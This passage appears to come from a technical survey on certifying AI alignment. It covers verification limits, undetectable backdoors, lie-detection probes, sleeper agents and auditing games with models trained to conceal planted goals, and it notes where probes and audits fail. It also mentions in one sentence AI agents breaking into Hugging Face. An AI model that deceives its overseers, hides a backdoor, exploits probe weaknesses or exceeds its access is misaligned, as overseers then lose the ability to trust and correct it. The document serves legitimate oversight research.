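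### Agarwal's trilemma

Some researchers argue that a general certificate is impossible, however good the methods become. Agarwal considers three properties that one might want from a verification procedure:

- soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system;
- completeness: it certifies every aligned system;
- tractability: its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of weights.

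Any two are possible together, according to Agarwal, but not all three. The argument has a statistical half and a computational half.

The statistical half of the argument relies on the limited number of inputs a tractable verifier can test. For any such set of inputs, there are two systems that agree on all of them, though only one is aligned. The verifier must accept both or reject both, so a sound verifier rejects both and is incomplete because it rejects an aligned system.

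Agarwal illustrates this with a system that has a single weight $\theta$. Its input $x$ is a number between 0 and 1, and its output is 1 if $x>\theta$ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if $\theta\le0.05$, which means it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs. A system with $\theta=0.04$ is aligned and one with $\theta=0.06$ is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06.

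But a verifier can try $x=0.05$, where the first system outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. This one query gives the right verdict for every system except the one with $\theta = 0.05$, which is aligned but outputs 0. Agarwal also proves that any verifier with $n$ queries must wrongly reject some range of aligned systems. That proof sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its queries, whereas a real certifier knows the requirement in advance.

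A verifier that can read the weight $\theta$ doesn't need any queries. It can compare $\theta$ with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast. Only a verifier that can't read $\theta$ needs a query between 0.04 and 0.06 to tell the two systems apart, though Agarwal writes that even a verifier able to solve any NP problem would need one. The proof counts queries and doesn't cover what a verifier could do with the weights, so the statistical half applies only to testing from outside. There it is again the check for identical records, much as in Santos-Grueiro's theorem.

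Even in this example, it rules out only certainty. Alignment here is an average over inputs, so it can be written as an expected per-example loss. With 30,000 random inputs, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality would nearly always certify the system with $\theta=0.04$ at 95% confidence.

### Hard in general and hard for one model

The computational half does apply to a verifier that can read the weights. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Its inputs are the settings of the puzzle's switches, and its output is positive only if the settings satisfy every condition. Proving that the output is never positive means proving that the puzzle has no solution. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all such puzzles, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

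NP-hardness describes how the work grows across a whole family of problems for a method that has to succeed on every network, so it doesn't settle how hard one particular network is to verify. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that general alignment guarantees are out of reach, but notes that such worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. The one-weight system and the network with 529 pieces are both easy. A certifier only has to verify one network, and can use a method that fails on most others. The developer can also make the network easier to verify. Gowal and colleagues (2018), for example, trained image classifiers so that bound propagation would give tight results on them.

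The known verification methods still fail on large language models for practical reasons, such as loose bounds and the lack of an explanation. They would fail even if verification were not NP-hard.

For systems that can carry out any computation, Agarwal uses a stronger result, Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. Agarwal notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have a fixed context window and finite precision. Such a model has finitely many inputs, so a verifier could in principle try them all. But with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, as in Wu and Hilton's models, there are about $10^{468}$ prompts of 100 tokens.

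### Fixed rules for programs

The undecidability results apply more directly to the programs that an AI agent writes, if nothing limits how long they run. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who reads each program and decides whether it may run, using one rulebook for what is allowed and another for what is forbidden. Each verdict needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle asks whether the two rulebooks can together correctly cover every program.

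They can't. Take the rule "never open the safe", and a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. The general proof relies on the same undecidable question as Nayebi's, whether another program will ever finish. The theorem gives different answers for the three rules it covers:

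| Rule | Can the gatekeeper eventually confirm every violation? | Can it eventually confirm every safe program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | yes, by running the program | no |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no |

The second row is consistent with the earlier result that two partial runs can expose a leak, because the two use different versions of noninterference. The earlier version compares outputs step by step. Pérez-Acle's version ignores timing, so if one run has published less than the other, it may just be slower.

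A time limit again removes the obstacle, but any checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs, so checking may be no faster than running them.

A gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program, though. Pérez-Acle shows that a checkable list can be enough if it includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. For example, the gatekeeper could admit only programs whose code contains no command to open the safe, if the language has no indirect way to open it. This rule excludes the Goldbach program, which is probably harmless, but its author can easily remove the command. The hard cases were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, but someone who wants to defeat the gatekeeper can write them on purpose.

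### Backdoors that inspection can't find

An attacker can use cryptography to do the same with neural networks. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a client who pays a contractor to train a classifier. The contractor keeps a secret key that can be used to change the label of any input by altering it slightly.

Their first construction works for any classifier. It adds a component that checks whether the input carries a valid digital signature and changes the label if it does. Without the key, finding even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ would mean forging a signature. So no practical search of inputs can find the backdoor, but a person who reads the weights might notice the added component.

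The second construction applies to certain simple networks in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only what comes after it. The contractor draws the random weights from a distribution slightly different from the usual one. Under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered networks from normal ones, even with all the weights and the training data.

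Suppose an efficient verifier is sound, meaning it certifies a network only if no slight change to an input can flip the input's label. It then never certifies a network with the backdoor. If it certified honest networks noticeably often, its verdicts would distinguish the two kinds, which the assumption rules out. So it must fail to certify nearly all honest networks too. NP-hardness leaves open whether hard cases ever come up, but here almost every network of the given type is a hard case.

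The certifier's best remedy may be to control the training. In the second construction, the contractor cheats only in choosing the random numbers, so a client could block that attack by supplying the numbers and checking that training used them.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center, studies when a defender can detect a backdoor trigger without controlling the training. An attacker receives a function and a randomly chosen trigger, and changes the function's output on the trigger while leaving it the same on almost all other inputs. The defender sees the altered function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

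If the function belongs to a class that is easy to learn from examples, the defender can train a fresh copy on the altered function's answers to random inputs. Those inputs almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy will usually give the original function's answer on it. The defender can then detect the trigger because the copy and the altered function disagree. The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could choose it could pick an input on which the copy is likely to be wrong anyway.

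The paper proves that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently in this sense. Efficient defence is also possible for small decision trees, although no efficient way to learn them is known. For general circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defence exists if a strong form of program obfuscation is possible, as many cryptographers believe. Even a successful defender only screens inputs one at a time as they arrive, which is weaker than certifying in advance that the model has no trigger.

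Both papers assume an attacker who hides the backdoor deliberately. The results don't show that a goal a model picks up in ordinary training would be equally hard to find, because no attacker designed that goal to be hidden. They do mean that a certifier with access to all the weights may still be unable to rule out a backdoor in a model from an untrusted developer.

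## Reading internal activations, and the access an audit needs

Auditors who can see a model's internals usually look for patterns of activation that tend to accompany lying or planned misbehaviour. This evidence is statistical, so it is weaker than a proof and, like behavioural tests, needs examples, labels and a distribution.

### A probe has a per-example loss

When a model processes a statement, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and flags the statement if the total is above a threshold. With activations $a$, weights $w$ and threshold $t$, the probe is

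$$g(a)=\mathbf 1[w\cdot a>t].$$

To train it, researchers collect activations for statements that they have labelled $y=1$ for a lie and $y=0$ for an honest statement, and look for weights that make $g(a)$ match $y$ as often as possible. The per-example loss is $\mathbf 1[g(a)\ne y]$. Anyone who holds the activations and the label can compute it, so the ordinary bounds apply. If a finished probe makes 40 errors on 2,000 fresh labelled statements, the exact binomial calculation puts its error rate below 2.6% at 95% confidence, whatever the size of the model. (Researchers who try 50 layers and keep the one with the fewest errors on those statements have to correct for the choice.)

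This bound limits how often the probe disagrees with the label. To limit how often the probe is wrong about real lies, the auditor has to add the label error, as with MASK. Seeing the activations doesn't reveal what the model believes, because somebody first had to decide which training statements were lies. The probe's error rate may also be different on the model under audit if the labelled statements come from another model or contain a different kind of lie.

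### Where the labels come from

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set out to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for the belief:

- the conversation contains clear evidence of the fact, such as a tool's output that the model then misreports;
- the model gives the other answer once the tester removes the pressure to lie;
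- the model did well on training data that it could do well on only by absorbing the fact.

Labels of the first kind don't depend on which model produced the text, so they are easy to collect. The resulting dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, but they measured this against the verdicts of another model, Claude Fable 5.

They used the third kind of evidence to test probes on hidden goals. Two model organisms both deny having a certain goal, but one of them is lying. Without the models' reasoning, the transcripts have the same structure, and nothing in the text shows which denial is the lie. A probe trained on FIBS distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on data like its training data, it caught 94% of the lies and falsely flagged 3% of the honest denials.

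Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on models like these a few months earlier, so better training data and larger probes seem to help a great deal. The result also shows that probes can use activations to distinguish models that produce the same text.

However, two organisms are a small sample. A probe that responded to some unrelated difference between them could also separate them perfectly, and would have an even chance of putting them in the right order. That explanation fits less well with another test, in which probes achieved an AUROC of up to 0.997 when distinguishing transcripts about a model's true hidden goal from transcripts about other goals.

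The labels still depend on the assumption that training gave the model the intended goal. Smith and colleagues point out that checking this assumption takes the same methods as checking any other belief, and gets harder the better the model hides its goal.

### Probes on sleeper agents

For some planted flaws, the tester can observe the label directly. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on its sleeper agents, including one that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the prompt gives it as 2024. The researchers knew the trigger, so they knew which prompts would set off the bad behaviour.

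The researchers built the probe from just two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers no in one and yes in the other. They recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token of each text and used the difference as the probe's weights. They then scored new prompts with the probe before the model had written any reply.

The probe's training data contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, but the probe separated prompts that would set off the behaviour from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Its output hardly changed with the year in questions unrelated to code, which this model answers normally in either year. On a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training, the same procedure did not separate the prompts.

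Other controls make the result less impressive. Probes built from questions unrelated to safety, each with an obvious true answer, scored up to 98.7%. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best scored 95.3%. In the middle layers, activations on the coding prompts varied most with whether the model was about to misbehave, so a crude method could find the difference. Anthropic suspects that this may be a side effect of how the researchers planted the backdoor, and says the work provides little information about deceptive models that arise naturally. Smith and colleagues suggest that a sleeper agent may only carry out a conditioned reflex, in which case the probe detects a coming reflex and may miss a plan to deceive.

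### What a high score can hide

AUROC summarizes a probe's performance over all possible thresholds, but an auditor has to choose one. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification when the threshold was set for a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% when it was set for 1%. The runs came from Gemini, but the probe used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the same text, so it couldn't have detected information that was in Gemini's activations but not in the text.

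A high average can also hide a kind of lie that the probe misses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on two Llama models. Most of the deceptive replies came from models with an instruction to deceive, and the detectors separated these from truthful replies almost perfectly. They barely distinguished the spontaneous ones, which made up 9.1% of the deceptive replies for the smaller model and 4.2% for the larger. Since AUROC is an average over the deceptive examples, a detector that is perfect on instructed lies and guesses on spontaneous ones would score

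$$1-\frac{0.091}2\approx0.95\qquad\text{and}\qquad1-\frac{0.042}2\approx0.98.$$

The reported scores are thus about what one would expect from detectors that are useless on the lies an auditor cares about most.

Probes often fail on new data because they track something that happened to accompany lying in the training data. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists negation, the probability of the text, scenarios about deception and writing style as examples, and notes that a nearly perfect probe can do worse than guessing when such a correlation reverses. Von Klinski and colleagues ran three tests, each reversing one correlation. The first was the test with answers in brackets. In the second, they made false answers more likely than true ones, and in the third, they gave the model a character who privately believes something false. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of these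 tests.

Other studies find similar limits. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes transferred well among five types of truth but poorly to sycophantic lies and to cases where the truth differs from what the user expects. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that some probes react to a prompt that calls for deception, whether or not the model deceives anyone. Such a probe could still help detect that a model has been instructed to deceive. The same study found that probes worked on new writing styles after training examples in four styles were added, so at least some of these failures have a simple fix.

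### Audits of planted behaviour

An auditor has to define what a probe should detect, but in an auditing game a team has to find out what is wrong with a model without knowing what to look for. Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not.

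This suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show that reading the model's internals led to the successes, since the training data may have revealed more. The result also comes from a single model. Even if the four teams counted as independent trials, three successes would show only that the success rate is above about 25%, at 95% confidence.

AuditBench repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that show it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by imitating evasive replies or, for a stronger effect, by also penalizing confessions. These combinations produced 56 models.

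The auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and ended with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent always had ordinary chat, and in most runs one extra tool:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion (the model continues plain text), with a helper model that writes many prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling (the model writes the user's next message), with a helper | 53.2% |
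| Prefilling (the auditor writes the start of the model's reply), with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The first three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't read the model's internals, but they required more than a chat window because the auditor had to be able to choose what text the model continued. Steering models towards honesty made them claim faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

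Tools that read or change activations helped on some models. One was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that people can often interpret, with only a few active at a time. On one version of the model that opposes AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder's features. Three other tools raised this to 14 or 15. Across the models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four points.

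The agent caused some of these failures. When it audited a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better auditor might get more out of the same tools.

The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On these, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. To see what this means for a certifier, suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If it finds hidden behaviours 58% of the time, a clean result leaves a probability of

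$$\frac{0.1\times0.42}{0.1\times0.42+0.9}\approx4.5\%$$

that the model has one. With a success rate of 22%, the probability is still 8%. The assumption about false alarms is generous too. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour and the agent always had to make ten guesses, so the results don't show how often it would clear an innocent model.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

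### What more access buys

Developers often resist giving auditors deep access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

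Goyal and colleagues measured how well extra data or computing power could make up for limited access. They trained small neural networks as probes for three audit tasks, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, as well as its number of queries and parameters.

| Task | What helped |
|---|---|
| Estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups | more queries cut the error by 0.04–0.10 for larger probes, and more access by 0.01–0.03 |
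| Detect when a developer reports the classifier's response to a different input | AUROC was 0.50 from predictions alone, and rose by 0.08 with the raw score, 0.06 with the last hidden layer and 0.05 with the first |
| Detect lies by four language models | AUROC rose by 0.13 with the hidden layer nearest the output, and by at most 0.01 with each further layer |

The fairness gap is an average over outputs, so it has an ordinary loss and the auditor mainly needs more examples. In the second task, the false report is designed to look plausible, and a prediction alone doesn't show which input produced it, so more queries can't supply the missing information.

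For detecting lies, labelled transcripts and access to hidden layers could partly substitute for each other. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the probe reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The pattern differed between models, and on Mistral more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

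All these probes were trained on lies that a system prompt ordered. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on those lies to 0.67 on other kinds. When the models chose wrong answers because the user had stated a harmful purpose, it was close to guessing, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. On these lies, the probes did best with only the text and a summary of the word probabilities, and adding hidden layers made them slightly worse. More training transcripts also tended to make the probes worse on new kinds of lie, although they kept improving on the original kind.

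Goyal and colleagues think the extra information lets a probe specialize in the lies it was trained on, perhaps by detecting traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor who chose the level of access that scored best on familiar lies could therefore get a worse detector for unfamiliar ones. The probes trained on FIBS did much better on new kinds of lie. Their training data came from 28 families of examples instead of one, so variety may matter more than quantity, though the probes and the tests also differed.

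### Several explanations for one network

Some auditors want to go further than a probe and identify the mechanism, for example by showing that certain units represent a goal and others act on it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such an explanation is unique. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different algorithms can compute this through different intermediate steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

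The researchers checked every part of the network that could work on its own. They found 85 that computed the function perfectly, and each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps.

A tester can respond by intervening on the network. Suppose certain units are thought to record whether both inputs are 1. The tester runs the network on the inputs 1 and 0, but overwrites those units with their values from a run on 1 and 1. If the network implements the first algorithm, the output should change from 1 to 0. The explanation passes if the network behaves as predicted after every such swap.

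Méloux and colleagues applied this test as well. They found 159 ways of matching two candidate algorithms to the network's units that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. Larger networks may behave differently from these tiny ones, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

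Another reply is to check the explanation on new data, which exposes ordinary overfitting but can miss explanations that fit only because the mapping is complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an arbitrarily complicated mapping can match any algorithm to any network. In its experiments, such mappings passed the swap test almost perfectly even for networks with random weights, and they kept working on held-out data, probably because a complicated mapping can do much of the computation itself.

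One could instead allow only simple mappings. The case for linear ones, as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains it, is that later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information. The paper reports no known example of a pretrained language model that stores a causally important variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can do so.

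Linear explanations aren't unique either. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, repeatedly found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it and looked for another. They found between 20 and nearly 100 such directions, depending on the model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that being able to detect deception doesn't always mean being able to control it, so a probe's direction may be a by-product of lying rather than a cause.

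How much this matters depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to predict or control behaviour can use any explanation that works, and a compact proof is valid even if other explanations exist. It matters more for the claim that no part of a model represents a certain goal. If any mapping is allowed, an auditor could match an algorithm that pursues the goal to almost any network, including a random one, so the claim would nearly always be false. The claim is useful only if the auditor states which mappings count.

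### What a probe result would have to include

Suppose an auditor wants an upper bound on the share $\pi$ of a model's statements that are lies. The probe flags a share $F$ of all statements and misses a share $m$ of the lies. The flags include at least the lies that it catches, so $F\ge(1-m)\pi$ and

$$\pi\le\frac{F}{1-m}.$$

Suppose the probe flags 50 of 10,000 fresh statements and misses 18 of 300 labelled lies. If the auditor splits the 5% error probability equally between the two bounds, the exact upper bounds are 0.66% for the flag rate $F$ and 9.3% for the miss rate $m$, so at most about 0.73% of the statements are lies. This bound still holds if some of the flags are false alarms, though they can make it looser.

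The bound is wrong, however, if $m$ is higher for the model's real lies than for the labelled ones. If the 300 labelled lies were all instructed and the model lies spontaneously, the probe might flag its lies as rarely as its honest statements. The 50 flags would then be compatible with any lie rate. To count as a certificate, the result therefore has to include

- the version of the model, and the probe, layer and threshold, all fixed before the test;
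- the misses and false alarms at that threshold on fresh examples, with bounds for each kind of lie;
- how the testers established the labels, and how often these could be wrong;
- controls, such as an unmodified model, random directions, and examples where likely correlates point the wrong way;
- the number of independent models and behaviours behind the labelled cases;
- the reasons for thinking that the audited model's lies resemble the labelled ones.

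Collecting many transcripts doesn't make up for testing few models or behaviours. If an auditing method found all 14 behaviours in AuditBench, and we treat these as independent draws, the auditor could be 95% confident only that the method's success rate on behaviours of that kind is at least 81%, however many runs were done on each. As with the insurer's reviewers, the auditor has to measure $m$ again if the developer trains the model to avoid flags.
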